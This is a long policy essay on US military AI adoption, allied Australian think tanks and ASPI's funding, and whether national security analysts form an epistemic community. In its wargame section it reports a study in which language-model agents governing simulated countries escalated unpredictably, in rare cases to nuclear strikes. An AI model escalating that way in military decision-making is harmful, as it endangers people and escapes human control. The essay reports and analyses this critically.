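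The Trump administration dropped the name in 2017, but parts of the effort continued. That April, Work had set up Project Maven to find objects in drone video automatically. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, is now the Pentagon's main AI software for command and control (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Palantir built it, and in 2026 the Pentagon's leaders ordered officials to make it a programme of record.

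As with the chip controls, an analyst, in this case Work, brought his own idea into office. But the Pentagon was already interested in autonomy. One of its advisory boards had reported on the subject in 2012, and that same year the department issued a directive on autonomous weapons, which a group led by Paul Scharre had drafted before he joined CNAS. Work added a strategy, a budget and his authority as the department's second most senior official. Someone else in his job would probably have bought more drones, but might not have organised so much around AI before most people in Washington were thinking about it.

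### What became of NSCAI's advice

NSCAI wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025, meaning that troops would have basic digital skills and the infrastructure and software to use AI widely in training, exercises and operations. Congress adopted much of the commission's advice on organisation but very little of its advice on spending.

| What NSCAI recommended | What happened |
|---|---|
| Give the Pentagon's AI centre a direct line to the top leadership | Congress placed it under the deputy secretary in the act for fiscal year 2021 |
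| Create a senior steering committee on emerging technology | The same act permitted one but did not require it |
| Set measurable goals for using AI | The act for fiscal year 2022 ordered a review and performance measures |
| Spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and development by 2025 | The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI for fiscal year 2025 |
| Spend 3.4% of the defence budget on science and technology | The request for fiscal year 2027 is about 1.7% |
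| Ask China and Russia to agree that only people may authorise nuclear strikes | Biden and Xi affirmed this for their two countries in November 2024 |

The $25.7 billion for science and technology that MeriTalk reports is 1.7% of the full $1.5 trillion request. Some of the work the commissioners recommended had already begun. The Pentagon opened its AI centre in 2018 and adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, a year before NSCAI's final report. Those principles came from another advisory board that Eric Schmidt chaired.

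No official has announced whether the forces met the 2025 goal, but a January 2026 AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, strongly suggests that they were not ready by the commission's own definition. In the strategy, Hegseth gave every part of the department 30 days to deliver data catalogues that a May 2021 memorandum had already required. He also complained of relying on AI models that were months or years old.

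### The latest laws and budgets

Congress has continued to write AI into defence law. In 2025 the House and Senate drafts of the annual authorisation act together contained more than 30 AI provisions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Beyond Export Controls*. The final act for fiscal year 2026 ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to develop common methods for assessing AI models and a steering committee to consider more advanced AI, including AGI. It also barred the Chinese company DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems.

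The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 is unfinished. Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by October the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. Field (2026) finds in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the House bill is friendlier to industry. The Senate bill has more reporting requirements and would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Lawmakers in both chambers worry that the Pentagon has not used the flexible buying powers Congress has already given it.

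An authorisation act sets policy and spending limits, but other laws provide the money, and much of the money for autonomy is uncertain. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* assigns $102.5 billion to "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", which is 29% of the $350 billion that depends on the special reconciliation procedure. Senate appropriators have moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-time requests into the regular budget because they think lasting improvements need steady funding.

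If the $350 billion does not arrive, the fallback of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is for the department to consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drones, according to Smith (2026) in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*. Such cuts would be a better sign of influence than any strategy document, because the services would have to give up weapons they wanted.

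### War games with AI in them

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame about a crisis in East Asia, set in a future where AI and autonomous weapons are common. Players acted for governments and could choose how much autonomy to give their machines. Some chose more autonomy to show resolve. The speed of the machines then led to escalation that the players had not intended, a danger that comparing the number of drones on each side would not reveal. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

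Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues used no human players in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Eight AI agents running on the same language model each governed an imaginary country for 14 turns, with options ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models from three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases an agent used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, and no officer or diplomat could overrule them. However, the method is easy to repeat, so the Pentagon could test each new model this way before giving it to a headquarters.

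Hegseth's strategy encourages more simulation. One of its seven main projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulations so that the military stays ahead of adversaries that use AI. The strategy also puts funding at risk for any exercise that does not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems. This will get commanders to try the technology, but it could keep them from learning whether it works. They would need to run the same scenario with and without AI, and the exercise without AI could lose its funding.

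A new group of outsiders is also helping to imagine future wars. In September 2026 Hegseth announced Project Meridian, which will identify the technologies the armed forces need to master. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists its directors as Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. Musk and Luckey run or helped found companies that sell to the Pentagon. NSCAI also included technology executives, but it had to meet in public.

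### Adopting AI quickly

In the January strategy, Hegseth calls the same contest a "race" and an "AI arms race", but the unclassified text never mentions China. The race has become a reason to hurry even with no named opponent or measure of who is ahead. He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law, and he lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers". He tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

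The case for speed starts with the Pentagon's record. Annett and Giordano report that Michael thinks the department has historically used too little AI. Scharre's estimate that the military may be years behind the best available systems supports that view. Hegseth's main evidence is the war in Ukraine. He said its lesson was that forces need a system that lets them adapt quickly, rather than any one type of drone. He has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, that would bring together the people who buy drones and the people who fight with them.

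The command is also moving fast. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memorandum of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin work. A new command of this kind needs a law, but according to the memorandum, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass one.

The war in Ukraine is good evidence that armies must replace and modify cheap drones quickly, but it is weaker evidence for the 30-day rule, which also covers the models that will help plan campaigns. Drone operators usually find out the same day if new software fails, while a headquarters may not notice for months that a model is giving it bad advice.

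Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that claims of an arms race are lowering the standard of safety for military AI, and they compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped create formal risk analysis during the contest with the Soviet Union. He proposed that a nuclear plant should expose people to no more risk than they accept in ordinary life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers can use a rule of this kind to judge when a system is too dangerous to use. Khlaaf and West think elected representatives and regulators should set the limit, but that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over the job.

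The argument is mostly historical and does not show that any particular military system is unsafe. But it exposes a gap in Hegseth's strategy, which requires measuring deployment speed, use and effect on missions but sets no acceptable failure rate. The 30-day rule makes the gap worse. If a full evaluation takes four months and a company releases a new model every two months, troops will have replaced each model before its evaluation is finished.

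*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, offers further evidence for caution. A majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they personally found acceptable, and respondents agreed that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI. They also gave Hegseth some support by naming speed of response as the biggest gap in defending against AI threats. The respondents were not a random sample, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey. In a foreword, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, and Philip Reiner recall that the Pentagon's early algorithms failed where data was worst, testing was weakest and the stakes were highest.

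The two sides often have different uses of AI in mind. A clerk can correct a poor summary, so giving all three million staff access to new models within a month is a reasonable risk. Another of the strategy's projects, Agent Network, covers everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth applies the same deadline to both, but the case for haste is much weaker for Agent Network.

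Outsiders are also finding it harder to learn who is responsible when a system fails. The Pentagon's AI office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, lists only two leaders on its website. In November its spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven programme.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account of their understanding in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it. The first is that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, the second is that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and the third is that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person being involved.

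These commitments are very different. Suppose a commander approves an attack at dawn and releases 200 drones, which choose their own targets until dusk. The first version seems to forbid this, since each choice of target is a military decision. Under the second, the answer depends on whether the attack is "major" and whether the drones still count as autonomous after one approval at dawn. The third allows it, because a person launched the operation.

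Existing definitions do not settle the matter. The Pentagon's directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The 200 drones would qualify, but the directive allows such weapons if they pass senior review and leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Because "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American and Chinese officials could accept the same wording and still build different weapons.

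*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent said the rivalry over AI would not affect it, which is doubtful if Scharre is right that rivals automate to match each other's speed. Each side would also have trouble checking on the other, because a satellite that can photograph a missile launcher cannot show whether an officer studied a target for ten minutes or pressed a button after one second.

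## Think tanks in allied capitals

Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI without America's allies, whose forces might fight alongside American ones in a war over Taiwan. Allied governments also have to decide whose chips and AI models to use, and analysts in their capitals offer three broad positions. Alignment means joining the contest with China on the American side. Sovereignty means avoiding dependence on either power, usually by building more at home. Hedging means keeping trade and technology links with both.

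Australia is a good place to compare the three because it is a close American ally, China is its largest trading partner, and in 2024 its government published a review of the think tanks it funds. But Australia makes nothing as hard to replace as Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, so its debate is a better guide to debates in allied countries with little leverage than to those in Japan or the Netherlands.

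### The June cut-off

On 12 June 2026 Australians lost access to Claude Fable 5, then one of the most capable AI models in the world. According to The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (2026), Washington cited national security, and Anthropic suspended foreign access the same evening. The Strategist is the website of ASPI, the Canberra think tank that produces the Critical Technology Tracker.

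Until then, an Australian could accept the race framing and assume that an American lead would be Australia's lead too. But the cut-off showed that if AI models are strategic assets, a government has a reason to guard them from its friends as well as its rivals. The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* (2026) warned four days later that governments were starting to treat the best models as national assets to be kept even from trusted allies.

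The Strategist article still framed AI as a "neck-and-neck race" between the United States and China, and warned that the restrictions might hurt the American side by driving foreign staff out of its laboratories. But it also called for Australia to work more closely on AI with Europe, Japan, South Korea and Canada. The second article, on 1 July, went further in arguing for sovereignty. It called a foreign off-switch a vulnerability in any system that runs government services, and said Australia should treat computing power as critical infrastructure.

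The same event could also support the case for alignment with the United States. Labor senator Raff Ciccone pointed out that the cut-off was brief. In *Australia must jump into the AI capability arms race*, he called for Australia to build up its own AI so that it could do its part alongside the United States.

### From alignment to hedging

The United States Studies Centre in Sydney comes closest to favouring alignment with Washington. Its *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI* argues that Australia has few advantages in developing frontier models and is unlikely to catch up with American companies. It recommends asking Washington to give trusted allies priority access to the most powerful models, as Britain is reportedly doing already. The centre calls a related strategy *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, although priority access would still depend on American permission.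 A signed agreement might make another sudden cut-off less likely but could not rule one out.

The Perth USAsia Centre uses stronger language. In *AI in Australia’s interests*, Kim and Brown (2026) call sovereign AI capability "essential" and say that relying on overseas providers leaves Australia exposed. Both centres get their federal grants through the American Australian Association, which also funds them itself. Their difference in emphasis is some evidence that a shared funder does not dictate what they publish.

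*Australia doesn't need to win the AI race*, published by the Lowy Institute, also in Sydney, argues against making victory in the race a national goal. It notes that Taiwan has specialised in making advanced chips, India in software and public digital systems, and Singapore in governance and skills, and argues that Australia should likewise build on what it already does well. In November 2026 the institute also published *US-China*, which describes "fierce AI competition" between the two powers. An analyst can hold both views, that two countries are racing and that a third should not join them.

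None of these institutes recommends hedging outright. The Australia-China Relations Institute at the University of Technology Sydney comes closest. Zhang (2026), writing there, accepts that competition is unavoidable but asks whether Washington and Beijing can keep it from causing a lasting technological split. Hedging is possible only if they can. Hedging is already difficult for countries that need American chips. *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race* (Carchidi and Soliman, 2024) describes American efforts to draw the United Arab Emirates away from Chinese technology. As one result, G42 made concessions to get its Nvidia chips.

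Most of these Australian writers therefore accept Washington's view that the United States and China are in a contest, but disagree about what that requires of Australia.

### Who pays for ASPI

The Australian government set up the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) in 2001 and still owns it. Its purposes under its charter are to give ministers an alternative source of advice on defence and strategy and to inform public debate. ASPI's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) reports income of A$14.3 million for the year to June 2025.

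| Source of income | A$ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defence department's grants for the Canberra and Washington offices | 6.50 | 45% |
| Other payments from federal departments and agencies | 2.98 | 21% |
| State, territory and local governments | 0.53 | 4% |
| Foreign governments | 1.44 | 10% |
| Companies, including arms manufacturers | 1.51 | 11% |
| Universities and civil society | 0.67 | 5% |
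| Events, interest and other income | 0.69 | 5% |

The first row leaves out almost A$1 million that the defence department paid for training and research, which ASPI counts among the other federal payments. Including it brings the department's share to about 52%. The US State Department paid about A$790,000, which was more than half of the foreign government money but only 5.5% of ASPI's income. ASPI therefore depends far more on Australian government funding than on US government funding.

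Some of ASPI's funders have an obvious interest in the subject. The Office of National Intelligence, which coordinates Australia's intelligence agencies, paid A$164,800 towards the Critical Technology Tracker. Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, paid A$100,000 for a project on "high-risk" technology vendors in the Asia-Pacific, a label that governments often apply to its competitor Huawei. Neither payment is evidence that ASPI changed a finding. ASPI says it uses internal and external peer review, and it publishes the amounts, so readers can see where to check for bias.

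### ASPI's part in China policy

The best independent account of ASPI's influence is the official review of Australian think tanks, *Independent Review of Commonwealth funding for strategic policy work* (Varghese, 2024). Peter Varghese, a former head of the foreign affairs department, credits ASPI with influential work on cyber security and foreign interference, and calls its research on the Uyghurs a textbook use of open sources.

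Varghese's clearest example of ASPI's influence is its June 2003 report on Solomon Islands, which he says is widely recognised as the intellectual precursor of the Australian-led mission there. The evidence that ASPI changed policy on China is less direct. Greene recalls in *Security think tank ASPI in search of new head after director leaves* that Beijing included ASPI's government funding in a list of 14 grievances with Australia in 2020. Beijing evidently thought ASPI mattered, but it may have been objecting to the publicity rather than to any effect on ministers.

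Varghese found that Australian officials make strategic policy largely inside government and that think tanks do not yet have a strong role in it, unlike in the United States. Several of the American analysts behind the 2022 chip controls gained their influence by becoming officials. People move between government and think tanks in Australia too (ASPI's executive director, Justin Bassi, had worked for a foreign minister), but Varghese does not describe a group of analysts taking a policy into government as the Americans did.

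### The review and its consequences

Varghese examined about A$40 million a year of federal funding for strategic research, events and training. He found the research uneven, and some people he consulted said they could predict an institute's conclusions before reading its work. He also found that the institutes concentrated on the American alliance and gave China, India, Japan, Indonesia and South Korea far less attention than they deserved. An institute that mostly studies the alliance is likely to treat AI as an alliance problem, whoever funds it.

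Varghese mainly criticised ASPI for what he called "op-ed overreach" by its previous executive director, whose opinion pieces often went beyond the institute's research and sometimes became partisan. He also blamed the governing council. The defence minister appointed all its members, so Varghese proposed that the opposition leader choose two and the council itself up to three.

Varghese also recommended ending federal funding for ASPI's Washington office, which had opened in 2022 with A$5 million from the defence department. One of the office's formal purposes was to influence American policy debates, which he thought was the Australian embassy's job. Through such offices, analysts can also bring ideas from an allied capital to Washington.

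In its response, the Australian Government (2024) accepted the Washington recommendation in full and the changes to the council in principle. It also decided that ministers would agree on research priorities for the institutes each year. Bassi replied that the changes would bring "greater government control" over independent think tanks. Senator Paterson's *Varghese review recklessly undermines our national interest* (2024), an opposition press release, said the changes would leave ASPI "neutered".

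The charge that the government was punishing a critic of China is plausible but incomplete. Greene reports that some in the governing Labor Party, which wanted better relations with Beijing, were uneasy about ASPI's scrutiny of China. But Varghese explicitly rejected cutting ASPI's funding for its views, and the government kept paying for the Canberra office. He also regretted that the previous government had stopped funding another think tank, China Matters. In the October 2026 podcast *What are think tanks for?*, Lim uses the case of China Matters to ask how an institute survives when its analysis conflicts with the political consensus. If the dissenting institutes are the ones that close, agreement among the rest is weaker evidence that they are right.

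Competitive funding is now replacing some of the old grants. Australian Defence Magazine's *Government announces strategic policy program* (2026) reports that the defence department will give research institutes A$59 million over five years, or about A$12 million a year. ASPI's A$4 million grant for Canberra alone would be a third of that annual amount. Applicants are expected to take account of the government's research priorities and defence strategy, and this could weaken the independent challenge that Varghese wanted. A ministry that decides which threats researchers study should not treat their attention to those threats as independent confirmation of its own view.

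Bassi will leave in 2027. The government said in its response that the council would appoint the executive director in consultation with the defence minister, but Greene expects the minister to make the final decision.

### How the framing travels

Ideas from Washington reach allied think tanks most directly through shared authors. Elsa Kania wrote an ASPI paper on China's AI while she was an adjunct fellow at CNAS, so Australians who read it as an ASPI publication were also reading a participant in the American debate. Shephard Media's *Australia looks towards space with force restructure, investment and training* summarises her argument that China's progress was closely entangled with talent and technology in both Australia and the United States.

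American money has a less predictable effect. In December 2025 ASPI published *The party's AI*, by Fergus Ryan, Bethany Allen and colleagues, on how China's AI systems affect human rights. The Human Rights Foundation, an American charity, supported the research (*HRF-Sponsored Research on AI and China Featured in The Washington Post*, 2025). The report is about how the Chinese state controls people, rather than which country has the better models. It supports the claim that Chinese leadership in AI would be worse for free societies, but not the claim that the United States must hurry.

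Intelligence agencies can spread a threat judgement by making it public together. In 2023 the intelligence chiefs of the Five Eyes, a partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, accused Beijing of sustained theft of intellectual property. The Strategist's *As China’s AI industry grows, Australia must support its own* repeats the accusation alongside four other pieces of evidence, all from the United States: OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek, an indictment of a former Google engineer, a report from a committee of the House of Representatives and figures from the security company CrowdStrike. The article largely keeps the threat judgement but changes the remedy, using the evidence to argue for an Australian AI industry.

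Joint projects and visiting fellowships create many contacts, but it is harder to show that they change anyone's views on AI. ASPI's partners include CNAS and CSIS in Washington, the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, The Hague Centre for Security Studies and Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research. In September 2024 ASPI took part in a war game on nuclear deterrence with an American weapons laboratory, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute and the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses. Its visiting fellows that year included officials from Japan, South Korea and France and an officer from the US Army War College. ASPI describes the research of four of these visitors, which covered subjects such as drones, space, India and Pacific security, but not AI.

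AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, could have a stronger effect. Its second "pillar" covers advanced military technology, including AI. Newsroom America lists an ASPI report of 2 December 2026 that proposes a common framework for decisions on this work, based on scenarios that the three countries would write together. Shared scenarios would help the countries build compatible systems. The scenarios would also give all three the same assumptions about the enemy, and a mistake in those assumptions would affect what each country buys.

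ASPI now has a separate programme on AI and security. Its *Job Ad* for someone to lead the programme, from October 2026, lists US-China competition as one subject, along with AI safety, Australia's place in the supply chain and global rules. The new leader will also have to raise outside money.

### The case against choosing a side

*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), a paper from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, argues that the arms race metaphor is "actively harmful" to middle powers, which it defines as all rich and middle-income countries except the United States and China. According to the paper, the metaphor suggests that their main decision is which side to join, when they should be finding out where their own economies are vulnerable.

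Part of the argument is that the metaphor comes from competition between companies. The leading AI companies are fighting for market share, and one company's gain is often another's loss. Most of them are American or Chinese, so it is easy to mistake their rivalry for one between nations. But countries can benefit from AI developed elsewhere, as they did from electricity.

About two-thirds of trade in manufactured goods consists of components, and every national AI system needs some foreign components. The Bennett School recommends that governments identify weak points in their supply chains with help from industry, support open-source models, use public purchasing to build up local firms and enforce competition law. It cites Vietnam, which combines a national champion and its own language models with foreign partnerships.

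The argument about supply chains is persuasive, but the essay offers little evidence that the arms-race metaphor itself causes bad policy. Its main example is Britain, which promotes its own AI companies while retreating from enforcing competition law against the big technology firms. The essay links that retreat to American political support for those firms, and Britain would face that pressure even if its government didn't think of AI as an arms race.

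Supporters of alignment reply that middle powers cannot be neutral when chips and models come from two countries. *The Wedding Photo in Beijing*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, cites an estimate that the United States controls about 74% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and warns that ethics guidelines give Australia no control over that infrastructure.

*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an Austrian paper, accepts much of this reply without concluding that everyone must join the race. Austria is militarily neutral, and its defence ministry cooperated on the paper. Späth argues that there are two contests. He thinks the United States and China are competing for a prize that goes to whoever is first, which is a stronger claim than the evidence on Chinese policy supports. He says everyone else can get good enough AI without building frontier models, because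 open models usually catch up within months. He considers full sovereignty implausible for almost every state, so he recommends that governments choose whom to depend on for each part of the system and negotiate the terms.

The alignment reply is stronger for chips than for models. American export law covers nearly all advanced chips, although Taiwan and the Netherlands also have leverage over them. Anyone can download an open model, such as China's Kimi, and keep it. An Australian ministry that ran Kimi on Nvidia chips would depend on the United States and China for its next upgrade, but neither country could remotely withdraw the copy the ministry already had.

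## Whether the analysts form an epistemic community

Analysts in Canberra and Washington mostly agree that the United States and China are in a contest over AI, but they often disagree about what their governments should do. Political scientists use the term epistemic community for experts who agree on more than the existence of a problem. An official can reasonably treat national security analysts' agreement as a finding if they form such a community. Otherwise, their agreement may show only that people with similar views chose the same line of work.

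### Haas's four criteria

Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*, asked how governments decide what they want when a problem is too technical for them to understand. Damage to the ozone layer was one of his cases. Few ministers knew what chlorofluorocarbons did in the stratosphere, so they relied on experts who did, and those experts could influence what each state took to be its interest.

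Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, and so about which policies would help
- tests of validity, meaning their own standards for deciding whether to accept a claim
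- a common policy aim, which they pursue because they think it will make people better off

Sharing these things does not make the members right. Haas says that such communities provide agreed knowledge, which may not be true.

A case study on whaling in the same issue distinguishes whale scientists from whaling industry managers and environmental campaigners. If a new survey found twice as many whales as expected, the scientists should raise their estimate of how many can be hunted safely. The managers wanted to hunt anyway, and many of the campaigners would still object. Haas considers this a main difference between an epistemic community and an interest group. If findings contradicted their causal beliefs, experts in an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on.

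A profession differs from an epistemic community. Economists share methods but not political goals, though Haas thinks a school within the profession, such as the Keynesians, could be an epistemic community.

The closest alternative to an epistemic community is the advocacy coalition, a term from the political scientist Paul Sabatier. Its members include officials, legislators, lobbyists, journalists and researchers who share core beliefs about a policy and work together for years. Sabatier ranks beliefs by how hard they are to change, and expects members to give up a belief about methods before one about goals. Dunlop (2011) points out in *Epistemic Communities* that Haas's framework has no such ranking.

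| Group | What its members share | Likely response to a finding against their policy |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim | Suspend or change the advice |
| Profession | Methods and causal beliefs | Revise the theory, with no joint policy to defend |
| Interest group | Values or material interests | Keep the policy and look for another argument |
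| Advocacy coalition | Core beliefs about policy | Change the method and keep the goal |

Researchers often use Haas's term "epistemic community" without applying his four criteria. Dunlop found 638 works that cited Haas's article, but few that checked for all four. Most used the term for any group of experts who advise on policy.

### Adler's study of arms control

The best precedent for a community of security analysts is the group of Americans who developed the theory of nuclear arms control during the Cold War. The group, which Emanuel Adler (1992) studied in *The emergence of cooperation*, included strategists at RAND, economists such as Thomas Schelling and physicists who advised President Eisenhower.

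Their central idea was stability, meaning that neither side would gain by striking first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the other side's. The remaining 100 could still destroy the attacker's cities, so attacking makes no sense. But if the attacker has defences that can stop 100 missiles, it might expect to escape retaliation. Defences that would be almost useless against 1,000 missiles can therefore make a first strike more tempting.

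The theory led to the surprising advice that both countries should leave themselves open to attack. Adler traces how these ideas became American policy, spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. So security analysts can form an epistemic community, and such a community can favour cooperation with a rival its members still regard as dangerous.

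At least one member said evidence had persuaded him. Jerome Wiesner was staff director of the Gaither study, a review of American defences that reported in 1957. He wrote that its conclusions convinced him nobody could really protect Americans in a nuclear war as long as the Soviet Union tried to match the American military effort.

Adler also found that the community combined several factions that shared common ground against their rivals. Some rivals wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and others thought a country could fight and win a nuclear war. National security analysts who disagree about chips could therefore still belong to one community.

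The historian Benjamin Wilson disputes the view that Cold War arms-control strategists were independent experts. In Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), an interview about his book, he says the strategists already wanted to protect retaliatory weapons before they had a theory of stability, and that they then applied the theory inconsistently, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. He says they represented weapons contractors and other powerful institutions, and always argued for more research and development.

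Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, says that a community's policy goals must come from its expert knowledge, or it loses authority with decision makers. If Wilson is right, the arms controllers fail this condition. The 1972 treaty is some evidence against Wilson, because it restricted a large weapons programme that contractors would have liked to carry out. But it did not ban research on missile defences, so it fits his account too.

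### Values

National security analysts largely share the same values. They want the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China, and think Chinese leadership in AI would be bad for free societies. Wessner doubts that export controls can secure lasting American leadership, but still wants it. The restrainers at the Cato Institute are an exception, since they want the United States to do less abroad.

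This agreement does not distinguish the analysts from other people in Washington, because most members of Congress hold the same values. It also weakens when those values conflict. In the July 2025 letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), the group's president and 19 others opposed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and told the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that the matter was "not a question of trade". Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China* (2025) reports that Lutnick had presented the sales as a trade matter, calling them part of negotiations over rare earth minerals.

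### Causal beliefs

Analysts disagree much more about what would keep the United States ahead. For example, they dispute whether to deny China advanced chips or keep it dependent on American ones. The signatories of the H20 letter favored denial, arguing that Chinese laboratories would build their next generation of models on the H20 and that each chip sold would use scarce components and factory capacity that American buyers needed.

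A Brookings commentary argues for keeping China dependent on American chips. It concludes that controls on the best chips make less sense now than they might have years ago, because they would shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and let Chinese chips replace theirs. As evidence that China can manage without American hardware, it cites a Zhipu model that was built with Huawei chips and is much cheaper than comparable American models.

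In a CFR briefing on the more powerful H200, a speaker replied that Chinese firms could not replace American chips soon. The speaker said that the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China, and that China had no plans to make one as good for two years. Both claims could be true, since a company can sell a model cheaply even if it has to use worse chips.

Some of the disagreement is about how much a delay is worth. CNAS (2025) describes the chip controls as a "strategic speed bump" that was never meant to be a complete barrier. CEPA, another Washington think tank, says that controls offer a temporary head start at best. The two estimate the controls' effect almost identically, but CNAS uses the estimate to defend the controls, while CEPA uses it to argue that they are not a long-term solution.

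The value of a delay depends on how fast AI develops. The Brookings commentary argues that Trump may be right to loosen controls if superintelligence is not imminent. This links the dispute over chips to the one between analysts who care most about the frontier lead and those, such as Chan and Scharre, who put more weight on adoption. Two analysts could agree on the facts about Huawei and still give opposite advice because they expect different things from AI.

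### Tests of validity

The analysts have no agreed way to settle their disagreement about causes, and they often lack even basic figures. Rhodium Group reports that in 2025 some American government sources estimated Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year, while others projected 700,000 or more. Nvidia had already shipped over 3.6 million Blackwell chips, about 18 for every Huawei chip on the lower estimate and about 5 on the higher one.

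Even if the analysts agreed on a figure, they might still disagree about what it showed. The higher estimate includes chips whose main parts Huawei got from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, through two little-known Chinese design firms. A supporter of sales could cite 700,000 as proof that China no longer needs Nvidia, while a supporter of denial could cite it as proof that the government had enforced its controls badly.

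Analysts have come closer to common standards for measuring AI models. Both sides can use CAISI's tests or Epoch AI's estimates of computing power. But those measure what China has, and nobody can observe what it would have had without the chip controls. Calling the controls a speed bump makes their effect even harder to test, because almost any amount of Chinese progress is compatible with some delay. As evidence of a delay, CNAS cites DeepSeek's founder, who said the controls were his company's biggest constraint, but it doesn't say how small a delay would mean the controls had failed.

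Better tests are possible, though neither side has agreed to be judged by them. Supporters of denial could state in advance how many months of delay they expect, and what they would recommend if Huawei matched the H200 before the end of 2027. Supporters of sales could state how much of the Chinese market they expect American companies to win back. The results so far are discouraging for supporters of sales, because few legal sales followed Trump's decisions on the H20 and H200, though Beijing approved some H200 imports.

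### Policy aims

How united the analysts seem depends on what they are writing. Joint letters show the most agreement, because people who disagree don't sign. The H20 letter had a single demand, to keep blocking sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nine of its 20 signatories were listed under think tanks or policy groups, including FDD, Hudson and CNAS. Eight were listed only as former officials, and the other three were an investor, a consultant and someone from the magazine American Affairs. This range of occupations is typical of an advocacy coalition. None of the signatories was listed under CSET, RAND, CSIS or Brookings, though some institutes may discourage their staff from signing such letters.

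Testimony and reports show much more variety. Chan told Congress that China was running several races at once, which implies a need for policies beyond chip controls. CSIS has published both Wessner's doubts about controls and work by Gregory Allen, who defends them. CNAS has recommended partnerships abroad alongside stricter enforcement. Nearly all these writers want American leadership, but that aim is too general to meet Haas's fourth criterion, because it can justify either selling the H20 or banning it. The arms controllers' shared views were specific enough to rule out a nationwide missile defence.

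### Opposing a president

The H20 letter is good evidence that these analysts do not simply follow the government. One signatory, Matt Pottinger, opposed Trump's policy despite having worked in his first administration. But interest groups also oppose presidents, as Nvidia did when it fought Biden's diffusion rule. The letter therefore shows that the signatories are committed to a policy, but not that expert knowledge led them to it.

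The reasons in the letter are more informative, and one of them is technical. The signatories said the H20 was better than the H100 at inference, or running a trained model, and that inference had become more important because it produced the gains in the latest reasoning models. If they were right, it made sense to reconsider a chip that the 2023 rule had allowed. Experts in an epistemic community should revise their advice in this way when the technology changes.

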